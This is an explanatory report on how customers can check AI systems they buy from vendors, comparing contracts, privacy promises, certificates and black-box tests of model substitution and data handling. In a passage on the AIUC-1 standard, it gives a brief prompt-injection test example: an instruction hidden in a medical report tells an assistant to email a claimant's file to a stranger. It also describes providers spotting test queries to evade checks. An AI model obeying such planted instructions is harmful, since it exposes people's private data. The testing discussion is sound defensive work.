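# Checking What Outsourced AI Systems Do, Compared with Relying on Vendors' Contracts, Certificates and Privacy Promises

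## What is there to check in an AI system bought from someone else?

Many organisations use AI systems that another company builds, runs and changes. A hospital may buy a tool that drafts letters, or a bank one that sorts complaints, without having the model behind it or the computers it runs on. The company that sells the system is the vendor, and the organisation that uses it for its own cases is the customer, which laws often call the "deployer". Assurance is any reason the customer has to believe a claim about the system, from a sentence in a contract to a mathematical proof. Customers can rely on the vendor's word, on certificates that other firms issue about the vendor, or on checks of what the system does. These cover different things, partly because the vendor is rarely the only company involved.

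### One request and the companies that handle it

Suppose an insurer has bought an AI assistant for its claims department. A claims handler pastes in a doctor's report and asks for a summary. Up to this point the insurer controls everything. It can remove the patient's name, keep a copy of the question, and later compare the summary with the report.

The request goes first to the software vendor, whose server adds text to the handler's question. Most web and app services add a hidden system prompt, according to *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* (2025). These standing instructions set the assistant's role, tools and limits. The vendor can read and store both the report and the summary. It can also rewrite the instructions at any time without changing the model, and the insurer would see only the resulting answers.

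Many vendors run no model themselves. Some send the request to a reseller or router, a company that passes requests on to one or more others. Developers use routers to manage access keys, switch between models, cut costs and keep a fallback, according to *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026). *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that the router can read the whole exchange, because the sender's encrypted connection ends there. The router decrypts the request and opens a second connection to pass it on. The sender cannot tell whether the answer that comes back is the original or a substitute.

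Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested 20 such relays in *What the Middleman Delivers*. They assumed that a relay's operator can change the instructions, choose another model, edit the answer, and report any model name or usage. The security company Dragos, cited in the Chinese-language article *OpenRouter 背後推論供應商的資料處理事件* (2026), observes that requests often pass through more than one relay, and that each can read the full prompt and answer.

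The inference provider comes next. It runs the model on its computers and returns the answer. *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading* (2026) gives Amazon Bedrock and Hugging Face as examples of platforms that host models from different developers, and places OpenRouter, a large router, in front of such services. The inference provider can ordinarily read the request too. It also makes choices the insurer cannot see, such as which exact version of the model to run and how coarsely to round the model's internal numbers to save memory and money. The threat review *LLM in the Middle* (2025) lists insiders at the cloud host or the developer who could alter settings, swap the model or read sensitive data.

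The model developer, the company that trained the model, is the last company in the chain. If it also serves the model, it is the inference provider and receives the doctor's report. If it has released the model for others to run, it may never see the request, although its training choices still affect every answer.

The summary then passes back through the same companies, each of which could change it. The insurer has only black-box access, meaning it can send inputs and read outputs but cannot see the model or the machines. Wu and colleagues point out that if the summary is wrong, the text may reveal a problem without showing which company caused it. Complaining is also difficult. According to a commentary from RUSI, a British defence think tank, end users may lack both the technical visibility and the contractual leverage to address problems further up the supply chain, while each supplier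 can reasonably answer that it is only one link in that chain.

### Five kinds of claim

Vendors make roughly five kinds of claim about their systems: which model runs, how well it performs, how it behaves when misused, where data goes and how long it stays there, and what will change without notice. A customer would notice some breaches during ordinary work but would miss others indefinitely.

One thing to check for is model substitution, which means serving a different or degraded model under the name of the one that was sold. Crude substitution makes the answers visibly worse, but mild substitution is hard to notice. The model name returned with each answer doesn't help, because whoever returns the answer also writes the name. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, mention higher profit margins as a motive, but also load balancing, where a provider reroutes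 requests because the model the customer chose is busy. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), an audit of unofficial resellers, found substitution widespread among the endpoints it examined.

Users can see some of how well a system performs. The claims handler will catch a summary that names the wrong illness if she also reads the report, but she will not learn the error rate that way, and people who trust a tool tend to stop reading the original. Some errors are discovered late or never, as when a system wrongly marks a claim as suspicious and the claimant gives up. In such cases, even a system that performs much worse than it should can appear to be working normally.

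Claims about misuse concern what happens when someone tries to make the system leak data, ignore its limits or follow instructions hidden in a document. Such attempts are rare in ordinary use, so a year without incidents is weak evidence of how the system would respond to one. Limits that the customer sets are easier to monitor. In the first round of their tests, Wu and colleagues found four relays that returned calls to an outside tool even though the request had switched tools off. A customer's own software can detect and block such calls.

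Customers are least able to check a vendor's promises about their data, because a company can keep every conversation and still return perfect answers. The strictest common promise is zero data retention, under which the vendor agrees not to store prompts and answers after serving a request, usually with stated exceptions. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (anoni.net community, 2026) defines it a little more loosely, as no *routine* storage after processing, which leaves considerable room for exceptions. The promise also binds only the company that made it, and it gives no protection against thieves. *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (Constantin, 2026) includes the quote "A privacy flag doesn't help when the attacker is already inside." The evidence in that case came from outsiders. *Three breaches, endless leaks*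 (Moore, 2026) describes planting canaries in two million prompts. Canaries are unique false secrets whose later use shows that someone read them.

An AI system may also change after it is bought. The vendor may promise to announce new versions, or may reserve the right to alter anything. Customers notice an abrupt change in style or a broken feature, but tend to miss a change that affects only some requests. Wu and colleagues repeated their measurements after 11 to 18 days. One relay had at first matched the official GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, but now scored about 25 percentage points lower on the same questions. Some of its answers now denied that the 2025 Nobel Prize in Literature had been awarded, while other answers to the same question were right. This is consistent with the relay sending some requests to an older model, though the test could not establish that. A customer who asked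 each question only once might well have noticed nothing odd.

### Credence goods

Economists studied purchases like this long before language models existed. They distinguish search goods, such as clothes, which a buyer can inspect before paying, from experience goods, such as wine, which the buyer can judge only after use. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) added credence goods, whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after use. Car repair is the usual example. The car runs again, but the owner does not know whether it needed the new part.

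The term has since acquired two senses, which *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) distinguishes. In the first, as with car repairs, buyers can see the result but do not know what they needed. In the second, as with organic food or dolphin-friendly tuna, buyers know what they want but cannot see whether they got it.

Zero data retention is a credence good. So is the identity of the model, if a substitute is good enough that the customer doesn't notice the difference. Resistance to misuse is a credence good until someone attacks the system and the customer learns from experience how well it holds up. Performance is an experience good when outcomes come back quickly, and otherwise a credence good. Whether customers can detect an unannounced change from experience depends on whether they kept old answers to compare with new ones. Some economists define credence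 qualities as those that are *expensive* to judge after purchase, so a cheaper test can move a claim from one class to another.

Dulleck and colleagues distinguish three ways that sellers of credence goods can cheat: supplying too little, supplying more than the buyer needs, or charging for something they did not supply. Sellers of AI services can do all three, and the last is especially hard to detect. Vendors commonly bill by the token, which is a word or piece of a word. In *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?*, Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) give the example of a model that produces "Damascus" as two tokens. The provider can report four tokens and double the charge, while the customer sees the same answer. Economists call this moral hazard, meaning that one party can profit from actions the other cannot observe. With some models, vendors also bill for intermediate reasoning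 that the customer never sees. Guo, Qu and colleagues (2026) note in *IMMACULATE* that inflating the token count for this reasoning leaves no trace in the output.

Competition does not necessarily keep such sellers honest. Chiu and Karni (2020), in *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods*, modelled two rival repairers whose customers can pay for a second opinion, and found no equilibrium without fraud. Their model leaves out reputation, which a large AI vendor would cite in its defence. But in a laboratory market with 936 participants, Dulleck and colleagues found that letting buyers recognise sellers they had dealt with before made little difference to efficiency. Letting buyers verify what they had received also had at best a minor effect. Liability, which obliged sellers to supply something good enough, had a large effect on efficiency.

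That is partly an argument for contracts over checking. But liability in the laboratory was a rule of the game, so a seller under it could not supply too little. An insurer with a well-drafted contract still has to discover that the vendor broke it and prove the breach to someone else. For claims that behave like credence goods, the buyer therefore needs both the contract and the check. Buyers also do not necessarily gain most when checking is free. In the model in *Trust, but Verify* (Kim, 2025), buyers get no surplus when verification is free or prohibitively expensive, and do better at some cost in between.

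### Kinds of assurance

A customer can get six kinds of assurance. A useful way to compare them is to ask what would have to be wrong for the customer to end up believing something false.

| Kind | What the customer relies on | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Promise | A contract term, a privacy policy, an answer to a questionnaire | The vendor does not do what it wrote, or a company further down the chain does not; an exception in the wording covers the case |
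| Certificate | An outside firm's opinion on the vendor's controls, such as a SOC 2 report on security and privacy | The examiner missed something; the opinion leaves out the relevant product or claim; the controls have lapsed since |
| Independent audit | An outsider's examination of the system itself | The auditor saw a different version from the one customers get, looked at too little, or depends on the vendor's goodwill |
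| Customer's own test | Answers to questions the customer chose | The questions do not resemble the real work; the test is too weak; the vendor recognises it and behaves better |
| Continuous monitoring | Records of use and repeated measurements | The breach leaves no mark in the records; the vendor wrote the records; staff ignore the alarms |
| Technical proof | Evidence from hardware or cryptography about what ran | The hardware has a flaw; the proof covers one link of the chain; the software it identifies is itself harmful |

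Later entries in the table are not better than earlier ones in every respect. A technical proof can establish with great confidence which program handled a request, but Xie and colleagues stress that it does not show the code is benign, so somebody still has to read the program. A promise is weak evidence, but it is the only entry that gives the customer a claim for damages. No test of the system's answers can tell a customer whether data has been deleted, because the answers look the same either way.

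### False alarms and power

Black-box tests compare samples of a system's output. A language model typically picks its words partly at random, so even an honest provider can give somewhat different answers when the same question is asked twice. Cai and colleagues frame the customer's problem as a choice between two hypotheses, that the answers come from the model the provider named or that they come from something else.

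A test's false alarm rate is how often it flags an honest system, and its power is how often it catches a dishonest or broken one. Both numbers matter, but people who report that a vendor "passed" often give neither. Cai and colleagues tested whether one statistical comparison could detect versions of smaller models with coarser rounding. With the false alarm rate set at 5%, its power was usually close to 5% as well. A test like that flags the altered model about as often as the genuine one, so the customer learns almost nothing from a pass.

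A test's power also depends on what the provider is doing. Wu and colleagues calibrated their own test by mixing genuine answers from GPT-6 Astra with answers from GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper related model, and running each mixture 1,000 times.

| Chance that an answer came from the cheaper model | Runs in which the test raised a flag |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 0% |
| 25% | 4.0% |
| 50% | 77.7% |
| 100% | 100% |

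So a relay that swapped a quarter of its answers would nearly always have passed. When the researchers replaced Luna with Claude Haiku 4.5, a less similar model, the test caught every mixture in which 25% of the answers were swapped. These figures probably overstate how well the test works, since the researchers chose their questions partly because cheaper models, including Luna, got them wrong. The zeros for honest service come from reusing the same pool of answers, and Wu and colleagues decline to treat them as a general false alarm rate.

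Repeating a test produces more false alarms, but it also gives even a weak test more chances to catch cheating. A customer who runs a test with a 5% false alarm rate every week should expect two or three false alarms a year from an honest vendor, and has about a 93% chance of at least one if the weekly results are independent. Guo and colleagues work through a case in which a provider cheats on one request in ten, and the checking method never raises a false alarm but detects only 1% of the cheated answers. Each checked request then has a one in a thousand chance of exposing the provider. The chance that the provider escapes *N* checks is 0.999 to the power *N*, which falls to 5% at about 3,000 checks, a small number for a service that handles millions of requests.

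The calculation holds only if the provider cannot tell a check from ordinary traffic. If it recognises every check, running 3,000 of them catches no more than running one. Cai and colleagues describe how a dishonest provider might try to spot checks by matching incoming questions against known test sets, then send the matches to the genuine model and everything else to the cheap one.

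## What do vendors' contracts and privacy policies promise?

The insurer in the earlier example has a contract with its software vendor, which has a separate contract with the model's supplier. If the model developer breaks a promise, usually only the software vendor can make a claim against the developer. Developers' standard terms still matter to the insurer, because a software vendor takes a risk if it promises more than its own supplier does.

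The main examples here are Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, as they stood on 23 November 2026, and the version of OpenAI's Services Agreement that took effect on 31 May 2025. OpenAI replaced that version on 1 January 2026, but ConductAtlas, a site that archives companies' terms, records the same liability cap and right to leave in both versions.

### The main clauses

A performance warranty is a promise that the product will work as described. OpenAI warrants that its services will match their documentation "in all material respects", but it writes that documentation itself and, in the same agreement, declines to guarantee accurate answers. Anthropic supplies its services "as is" and leaves the customer to judge whether an answer suits its purpose. If the assistant puts the wrong illness into a claims summary, the error probably breaches neither contract. According to Mack's *Navigating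 AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law*, vendors argue that rigid warranties are hard to enforce because AI is probabilistic. That is a good reason not to promise that every answer will be right, but a weaker one for refusing to promise an error rate on an agreed set of cases.

A compliance warranty is a promise to obey the law. Anthropic promises to follow the laws that apply to providing the service, and the customer promises to follow those that apply to using it. If an insurer used the system to deny claims in a discriminatory way, it probably could not accuse Anthropic of breaching this clause, even if the bias came from the model.

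Anthropic and OpenAI both promise substantial limits on how they use business customers' data. Anthropic may not train models on these customers' content. OpenAI may use the content only to provide the service, comply with the law, enforce its policies and prevent abuse, unless the customer agrees to other uses.

An indemnity is a vendor's promise to defend the customer against someone else's claim and to pay what a court awards. OpenAI and Anthropic both cover claims that their services or answers infringe intellectual property, such as a copyright, but with wide exceptions. OpenAI's *Service terms* of 13 November 2026 remove this cover for an answer if the customer modified it, combined it with another company's products, or ignored relevant safety or citation features. An insurer whose staff edit the assistant's letters before posting them has arguably modified its answers. Microsoft's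 *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations* requires customers of its Azure OpenAI service to put a list of safeguards in place before Microsoft will defend them. Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's indemnity covers harm caused by a wrong answer.

Both companies cap the amount one side can recover from the other at the fees the customer paid over 12 months, and both generally exclude lost profits and other indirect losses. Neither cap applies to the indemnity for intellectual property. OpenAI also lifts its cap for gross negligence and wilful misconduct. Anthropic lists no such exception, although the applicable law may impose one. A customer might therefore have an uncapped claim if OpenAI deliberately swapped in a cheaper model, but would have to prove intent. Both companies send disputes to arbitration, and Anthropic's customers also give up the right to join a class action, in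 which many customers with small losses could share the cost of a claim.

Contracts give customers few rights to audit vendors. OpenAI will send a customer its latest report from an independent auditor on its security controls once a year, on written request, and the customer must keep the report confidential. The main text of Anthropic's terms gives customers no right to inspect anything, though a separate addendum governs how the company processes their data. Anthropic can, however, ask customers for information to check that they are following its usage policy.

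Finally, the vendor usually keeps the right to change the product. OpenAI may update its services and must notify the customer only if an update "materially reduces" what they can do. The customer then has five business days to decide whether to end the contract, on 30 days' notice. An update that improved the model overall but made it worse at reading doctors' reports might never trigger that notice. Anthropic's terms do not mention notice of model changes, and new terms can take effect 30 days after the company posts them. Even careful readers can miss changes to a vendor's terms. SAMexpert, a licensing consultancy, found that Microsoft had removed a paragraph about its copyright commitment without listing the removal among its changes, although the commitment itself remained.

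Large customers can bargain for better terms. Charkoudian and Tene, two lawyers writing for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, say developers typically offer more protection, including higher caps, for a higher price. They also describe "AI addenda", extra terms in which a vendor may agree to keep logs, report problems that affect reliability, or take steps against bias. But developers reserve fully negotiated deals for their largest customers.

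### How typical are these terms?

The most widely quoted figures on AI contracts come from TermScout, a company that rates and certifies technology contracts. Mack published them through CodeX, a legal technology centre at Stanford, and compared AI vendors with online software vendors in general.

| Term in the contract | AI vendors | Wider market |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor claims rights to use data beyond what the service needs | 92% | 63% |
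| Vendor caps its own liability | 88% | 81% |
| Contract caps the customer's liability | 38% | 44% |
| Vendor indemnifies against intellectual property claims | 33% | 58% |
| Vendor commits to complying with all applicable laws | 17% | 36% |
| Vendor warrants that the product matches its documentation | 17% | 42% |

The 58% figure comes from PYMNTS's *Enterprise SaaS Contracts Are Secret AI Training Licenses*, a trade news report on the same analysis. The two 17% figures measure different promises.

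These numbers deserve less confidence than their frequent repetition suggests. Mack describes "a sampling of contracts" but does not say how large it was or when TermScout collected it. The five different AI percentages could all come from as few as 24 contracts, or from many more. If there were only 24, each 17% would represent four contracts, and chance could explain part of the gap with the wider market. Contracts on a certification platform may also differ from contracts in general.

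The 92% figure covers any use of customer data beyond what the service needs, so it is not the share of contracts that let vendors retrain models on that data. Mack reports only that "many" do. The two big developers both offer the indemnity that two-thirds of the sampled vendors left out, so they are poor guides to the rest of the market. The 88% figure for liability caps is weak evidence about AI in particular, because software vendors cap their liability nearly as often.

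### Privacy policies

A contract binds a vendor to a particular customer, while a privacy policy tells everyone what the company does with data. Charkoudian and Tene note that developers give themselves much more freedom with consumers' information than with businesses' information. In *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025), Jennifer King and colleagues at Stanford examined the policies that six large US developers apply to consumers. All six appeared to train on users' chats by default, and some kept chats indefinitely. A claims handler who pastes a medical report into her personal chatbot account may therefore put the report under these weaker terms, whatever her employer negotiated.

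Smaller companies' policies are often vague. *Two-thirds of AI companies fail to clearly explain what happens* (Sandle, 2026) reports on a review of 500 AI companies by Cybernews, a commercial website that publishes security news and product rankings. The reviewers found most of the companies unclear about what they do with data. This is a commercial ranking, and it depends on the reviewers' idea of a clear explanation. A vague policy isn't evidence that a company misuses data, but it gives customers few commitments to hold the company to.

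Before generative AI existed, vendors wrote terms that gave them a right to "improve" or "enhance" their products. PYMNTS points out that vendors may read this right as permission to train models. In November 2025, users of the design software Figma filed a proposed class action alleging that it had automatically opted them into AI training without telling them. Figma denied training on customer data without explicit authorisation.

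### What zero data retention leaves out

OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) calls zero data retention "a clear promise", but the details are in technical documentation. The exceptions below come from OpenAI's data guide for developers, as of November 2026, and Anthropic's *API and data retention*, as of December 2026.

| Exception | Examples |
|---|---|
| Legal duties | Anthropic may keep data where the law requires it |
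| Suspected misuse | Anthropic may keep flagged exchanges for up to two years; OpenAI keeps images that its software flags as possible child sexual abuse material |
| Features that need storage | Uploaded files, batches of queued requests and agents that the developer hosts are generally outside both companies' arrangements |
| Particular models | Anthropic normally requires 30 days' retention for its newest models; OpenAI can make a model ineligible for a particular customer after giving written notice |
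| By-products | OpenAI may hold encrypted data derived from a prompt for up to 24 hours, to speed up later requests |
| Other companies | Outside tools that the customer connects follow their own policies |

Anthropic also keeps the results of the automated safety checks it runs on these customers' requests. If a check flags the doctor's report, the result is a record of that flag, not a copy of the report.

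A customer can accidentally send data that its zero data retention arrangement doesn't cover. Anthropic warns that its system generally won't block a request that uses an ineligible feature, so the request succeeds and Anthropic stores the data under its ordinary rules. Anthropic also sets up zero data retention separately for each organisation, so a new subsidiary may not be covered.

Vendors can also withdraw the option. In mid-2026 Anthropic introduced the 30-day requirement with Claude Fable 5 and its other most capable models. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that the change led companies such as Microsoft to restrict their staff's use of the models. Anthropic's reason was that some misuse, including attacks using a business customer's stolen credentials, shows up only across many requests. After talking to more than 100 business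 customers, Anthropic announced a system that would store the monitoring data in the customer's own cloud account, and in the meantime it let eligible customers use Fable 5.1 without retention. OpenAI had announced a similar system two weeks earlier. Customers therefore have some influence over these terms, at least when many large ones object together.

### The order to keep deleted chats

A court can require a company to keep data it has promised to delete. The New York Times and other publishers sued OpenAI for copyright infringement, and argued that deleted ChatGPT conversations might show users getting their articles without paying. According to Malwarebytes' *OpenAI forced to preserve ChatGPT chats*, Judge Ona Wang declined to order OpenAI to preserve the chats in January 2025, but asked why it couldn't separate and anonymise the data of users who had requested deletion.

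By June, a judge had ordered OpenAI to keep output that it would otherwise have deleted, even when a user had pressed delete or chosen a temporary chat. The order affected users of the Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans, and developers without a zero data retention agreement, according to VentureBeat's *Sam Altman calls for AI privilege as OpenAI clarifies court order*. OpenAI put the chats in a separate system that only a small number of legal and security staff could open, and protested that the order conflicted with its privacy commitments.

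OpenAI's duty to keep new chats ended on 26 September 2025, according to its *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025). Willison (2025) quotes a report that the chats already saved would remain accessible in the case, and that OpenAI still had to keep data from accounts that the Times had flagged.

The order did not apply to customers with Enterprise or Edu subscriptions or to developers with zero data retention agreements, so a better contract made a practical difference for them. The Team plan was also sold to organisations, but the order covered it, so paying for a business subscription was not enough to be exempt.

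### What a broken promise is worth

Suppose a customer pays a vendor $200,000 a year, and a broken promise costs it $2 million. The contract caps liability at 12 months' fees. The customer has a 30% chance of both discovering the breach and proving it. Its expected recovery is the chance of success multiplied by the loss or the cap, whichever is smaller:

0.30 × $200,000 = $60,000

That is 3% of the loss, before legal costs. If the customer were certain to prove the breach, it would recover 10%. Without the cap, a 30% chance of proof would give an expected recovery of $600,000, or 30% of the loss, so in this example the cap reduces the expected recovery more than the difficulty of proof does.

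In this example, a test that doubled the chance of proving the breach would raise the expected recovery by only $60,000. The better reason to test is that it may reveal the fault before the loss grows to $2 million.

Even an indemnity outside the liability cap is worth only what the vendor can pay. Vendors often rely on insurance, but the law firm Honigman warns in *The AI Insurance Gap and What It Means for Technology Contracts* that the professional liability policies technology companies buy often exclude losses from invented answers and from infringement of intellectual property. For 2026, the body that drafts standard US policy forms introduced optional exclusions that remove generative AI from general business liability cover. Being named on the vendor's policy doesn't help a customer if the policy excludes the loss. The customer can't count on its own insurance either, since technology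 liability policies are meant for companies that sell technology. Specialist AI cover exists but is new, and many vendors have not bought it. These gaps matter most with a small software vendor, which may have no other way to pay a large claim.

Regulators can act where no customer has enough at stake to sue, and they can obtain remedies that few customers could win for themselves. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can pursue companies for unfair or deceptive practices, which include breaking a published promise. According to PYMNTS, the FTC warned in February 2024 that quietly rewriting privacy commitments to allow AI training may break the law. It had already accused Everalbum, a photo storage app, of telling users it would delete their photos if they deactivated their accounts, then keeping them. Under a 2021 settlement, Everalbum had to delete those photos and the facial recognition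 models it had built with users' pictures.

The FTC has applied the same law to claims about performance. In 2025 it acted against Workado, which had advertised a tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC alleged that independent testing had found the tool to be 53% accurate on general text, and its order barred the company from making such claims without evidence. The FTC had the power to enforce the law, but it needed a test to show that the claim was false. It can also act against only a few of the many companies that make such claims, and its orders don't necessarily compensate customers.

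### The case for contracts

Unlike tests, contracts settle in advance who must act and who must pay when something goes wrong, which matters when a request passes through four or five companies. They also cover conduct that can't be detected from the system's answers, such as a vendor keeping a copy of a prompt or letting its staff see it. If a leak, a lawsuit or a former employee later exposes a breach, the customer has a legal claim.

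The $60,000 calculation also understates how far a contract deters a vendor. A vendor that substitutes a cheaper model often does so for many customers at once, and a customer who proves it can alert the others. If 500 customers with the same terms all proved the breach, the vendor would owe $100 million even with the cap, and it would probably lose much of their future business. This deterrence still depends on somebody discovering the breach.

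Contracts can make that discovery more likely. A customer with enough bargaining power can ask for logs, advance notice of model changes and permission to test. Mack suggests tying warranties to specific performance measures, with remedies such as service credits or retraining the model. A warranty that the assistant will name the correct illness in 98% of summaries would give the insurer something definite to enforce. The contract would also have to specify which reports count, who checks the summaries against them, and how many summaries they must check before a shortfall counts as a breach.

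## What do security and AI certificates examine?

For many customers of smaller vendors, the only outside evidence about security is an auditor's report like the one OpenAI provides. In the United States, this is usually a SOC 2 report, an accounting firm's opinion on whether a company's stated security and privacy controls exist and operate. Newer schemes certify how a company manages AI, and some include tests of the AI system itself.

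### How a SOC 2 report is made

The vendor first chooses which categories the report will cover. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), which sets the rules, has five: security, availability, confidentiality, privacy and processing integrity. Amy Pawlicki, an AICPA vice president, says in the Journal of Accountancy's *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know* that a report can cover any combination of them.

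The vendor then describes its system and lists its controls, the routines and settings that protect the system, such as encrypting laptops or removing access when someone leaves. Its managers sign a statement that the description is accurate. A licensed accounting firm judges whether the controls suit the risks, designs a test for each one, and collects evidence by checking settings, questioning staff and sampling records. The firm then writes up the results and gives its opinion. The tests and conclusions must be the firm's own work.

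A type I report gives an opinion on whether the controls were in place and well designed on a single date. A type II report covers a period, often three to twelve months, and adds an opinion on whether the controls worked throughout it. Pawlicki says vendors should repeat the examination every year. Accountants call this work "attestation", but it is unrelated to remote attestation, in which hardware signs a statement about the software it is running.

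Pawlicki also objects to calling SOC 2 a certification, because two vendors with the same badge may have had quite different things examined. A customer has to read the report to find out what was examined. The accountants can give a clean opinion even if some tests found exceptions, which the report lists. The report may also leave out the vendor's own suppliers. If the report on the insurer's claims assistant excludes the inference provider, the insurer needs a second report to cover that company.

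### What the accountants test

Patrick McKenzie, a writer on finance and software who once served as a compliance officer for US health privacy law, explains in *Delve into compliance theatre* that companies have repeatedly lost private data because an employee left, kept the work laptop and sold it. A vendor might therefore list, as one of its controls, that it recovers the laptop of every employee who leaves.

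In McKenzie's example, 117 people left the vendor during the period. The auditor picks nine of them from the vendor's spreadsheet and asks whether each laptop came back and how long it took. McKenzie says staff often go quiet briefly, then send each other terrified messages. The vendor sincerely believed it always got its laptops back, but nobody had checked.

The auditor does not look at the other 108 laptops. If ten of the 117 never came back, a random sample of nine would miss all ten about 43% of the time. The test is much better at finding a control that hardly works than one that fails occasionally. It also relies on the vendor's list of leavers being complete, which the auditor should check separately. It cannot show whether an employee copied files before handing the laptop back.

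None of this concerns the model's answers. The vendor could recover all 117 laptops and still sell an assistant that names the wrong illness in one summary out of ten. The closest of the five categories is processing integrity, which covers whether a system processes data completely and accurately, but a vendor can leave it out. Even if the vendor includes it, the accountants test the controls the vendor listed. If one of these is a monthly review of 50 summaries, they would check that the reviews took place and that someone followed up the errors, but they would not normally read thousands of medical reports to measure the error rate themselves.

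A SOC 2 report can partly support a vendor's promise about data. If the vendor lists a control that deletes prompts after 30 days, the accountants can examine the deletion settings and logs, which the customer cannot see. They would probably not detect a copy of the prompts that the vendor left out of its description.

### ISO/IEC 42001

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures an organisation uses to manage its AI.

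A vendor seeking the certificate decides which products and activities to include, writes an AI policy, and assesses the risks of its systems and their possible effects on people. It then works through the 38 controls in the standard's annex and justifies any it leaves out. After the vendor audits itself, an outside certification body examines it in two stages. The auditors first review the documents, then interview staff and look for evidence that the vendor follows its own procedures. The certificate normally lasts three years, with a smaller surveillance audit at least once a year.

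One of the 38 controls requires the organisation to define and document how it verifies and validates its AI systems. For the claims assistant, an auditor would look for a written test procedure, criteria for passing, and records showing the vendor applied them before release. The standard sets no minimum accuracy. A vendor could satisfy this control by requiring 90% of summaries to name the right illness, measuring 91% and recording the result, even if the insurer needs 98%.

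The certificate is still useful evidence that the vendor makes someone responsible for errors, keeps test results and considers who might be harmed. A vendor without these practices is unlikely to notice when its product gets worse. But the certificate covers only activities in its stated scope, which may not include the product the insurer bought.

### AIUC-1

The AIUC-1 standard comes closer to examining what an AI system does. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup that also arranges insurance for AI agents, launched it in 2025. An agent is an AI system that can take actions, such as looking up a claimant's file or sending an email. The standard covers data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and effects on society.

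An accredited auditor reviews the vendor's policies and safeguards, much as in the other schemes. Testers also send the agent difficult or hostile inputs and check for harmful answers, invented facts, unsafe use of tools and vulnerability to attack. For example, a tester could hide an instruction in a doctor's report telling the claims assistant to email the claimant's file to a stranger, then see whether it does. The certificate lasts a year, but the standard calls for outside technical tests at least every three months, because a change of model or instructions can invalidate an earlier result.

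A pass shows that the tested version of the agent handled the testers' inputs well enough. It does not give the error rate on this insurer's medical reports, and the vendor could change the model the day after a test. AIUC also has a commercial interest in the standard's success. Selling insurance could make AIUC stricter, since claims caused by badly tested agents lose insurers money, but that depends on how much of the loss AIUC itself would bear.

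| Scheme | What the examiner checks | How often | Does the examiner test the AI's answers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2, type I | Design of the vendor's listed controls on one date | Often once, before a type II report | No |
| SOC 2, type II | Design and operation of those controls over a period | Usually every year | Not normally |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | The organisation's procedures for managing AI | Every three years, with yearly surveillance | No, but checks that the vendor has a procedure for testing |
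| AIUC-1 | Safeguards, policies and the agent's behaviour | Every year, with technical tests every three months | Yes, on the testers' inputs |

### The Delve affair

All these schemes depend on somebody doing the examination properly. In March 2026 an anonymous investigation alleged that hundreds of companies held SOC 2 reports issued without a proper examination.

Delve, a startup founded in 2023 and valued at $300 million, sold software that helped companies obtain SOC 2 reports and similar documents. Its clients were mostly vendors, who showed the reports to their own customers. In late December 2025, several hundred clients received an email saying that Delve had left a spreadsheet of links to their confidential reports open to the public, and that the reports were fraudulent. Some of the clients shared what they knew with each other, and one published the results as *Delve* (2026) under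 the pseudonym DeepDelver.

DeepDelver alleged that Delve wrote the auditors' conclusions itself, supplied clients with invented evidence such as minutes of board meetings that never took place, and used accounting firms that signed whatever they received. Of the 494 SOC 2 reports in the leak, 493 shared the same sentence about security software. All 259 type II reports had identical tests and conclusions. In every one, the auditor could not test how the company handled security incidents "because there no security incidents reported", with the same word missing. Some drafts contained the auditor's verdict before the client had filled in the description of its company.

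Delve denied the allegations. In December its chief executive, Karun Kaushik, told clients that human error had exposed the document, that the claims about the audits were false and that the clients' reports were valid. According to IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), Delve replied after the article appeared that independent auditors, not Delve, issue the final opinions, and that it supplied standard templates, not ready-made evidence. It also said that clients could choose their own auditors. On 3 April the founders called the allegations a "coordinated smear campaign" built on fabricated claims and data taken out of context, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026).

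Templates could explain much of the repetition, but they are a poor explanation for identical findings of fact. Small software companies use similar cloud services and face similar risks, and McKenzie says SOC 2 deliberately sets a low, common bar of routine competence. Kaushik described the leaked files as drafts, and an auditor could in principle replace a stock conclusion after doing the work. But all 259 type II reports stated that the company had lost no customers during the period. If each company independently had a 5% chance of losing one, the chance that none did would be about one in 590,000. So either those conclusions were placeholders or many of them were false. The signed final reports and the auditors' working papers could show which.

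Y Combinator, the startup investor that had backed Delve, removed the company from its directory in early April. Y Combinator's chief executive, Garry Tan, said it had asked Delve to leave because trust had broken down, according to Hills's *$300M Startup Delve Dropped by Y Combinator After Compliance Scandal Claims*. One of Delve's founders called this "parting ways". Delve offered clients free new audits. On 21 April a class action naming Delve reached a federal court in California, according to Wemoral's *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker*, a post by a company that sells whistleblowing software. The allegations were still unproven a month later, as Chio noted in *SOC 2 Is Broken. The Delve Scandal Is Showing Us How* (2026).

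### Why so few people noticed

Each client normally saw only its own report, and accountants restrict SOC 2 reports to specified readers. Two reports could look different even side by side, because a longer company name or larger logo moved the text onto other pages. DeepDelver found the repetition by searching hundreds of files at once.

Many recipients didn't read the reports. DeepDelver says quite a few large companies ticked a box and moved on. McKenzie says purchasing software began automatically requesting SOC 2 documents from every supplier, including his own one-person business, possibly without anyone at the buyer knowing. A buyer's staff may only need to show that they collected the document.

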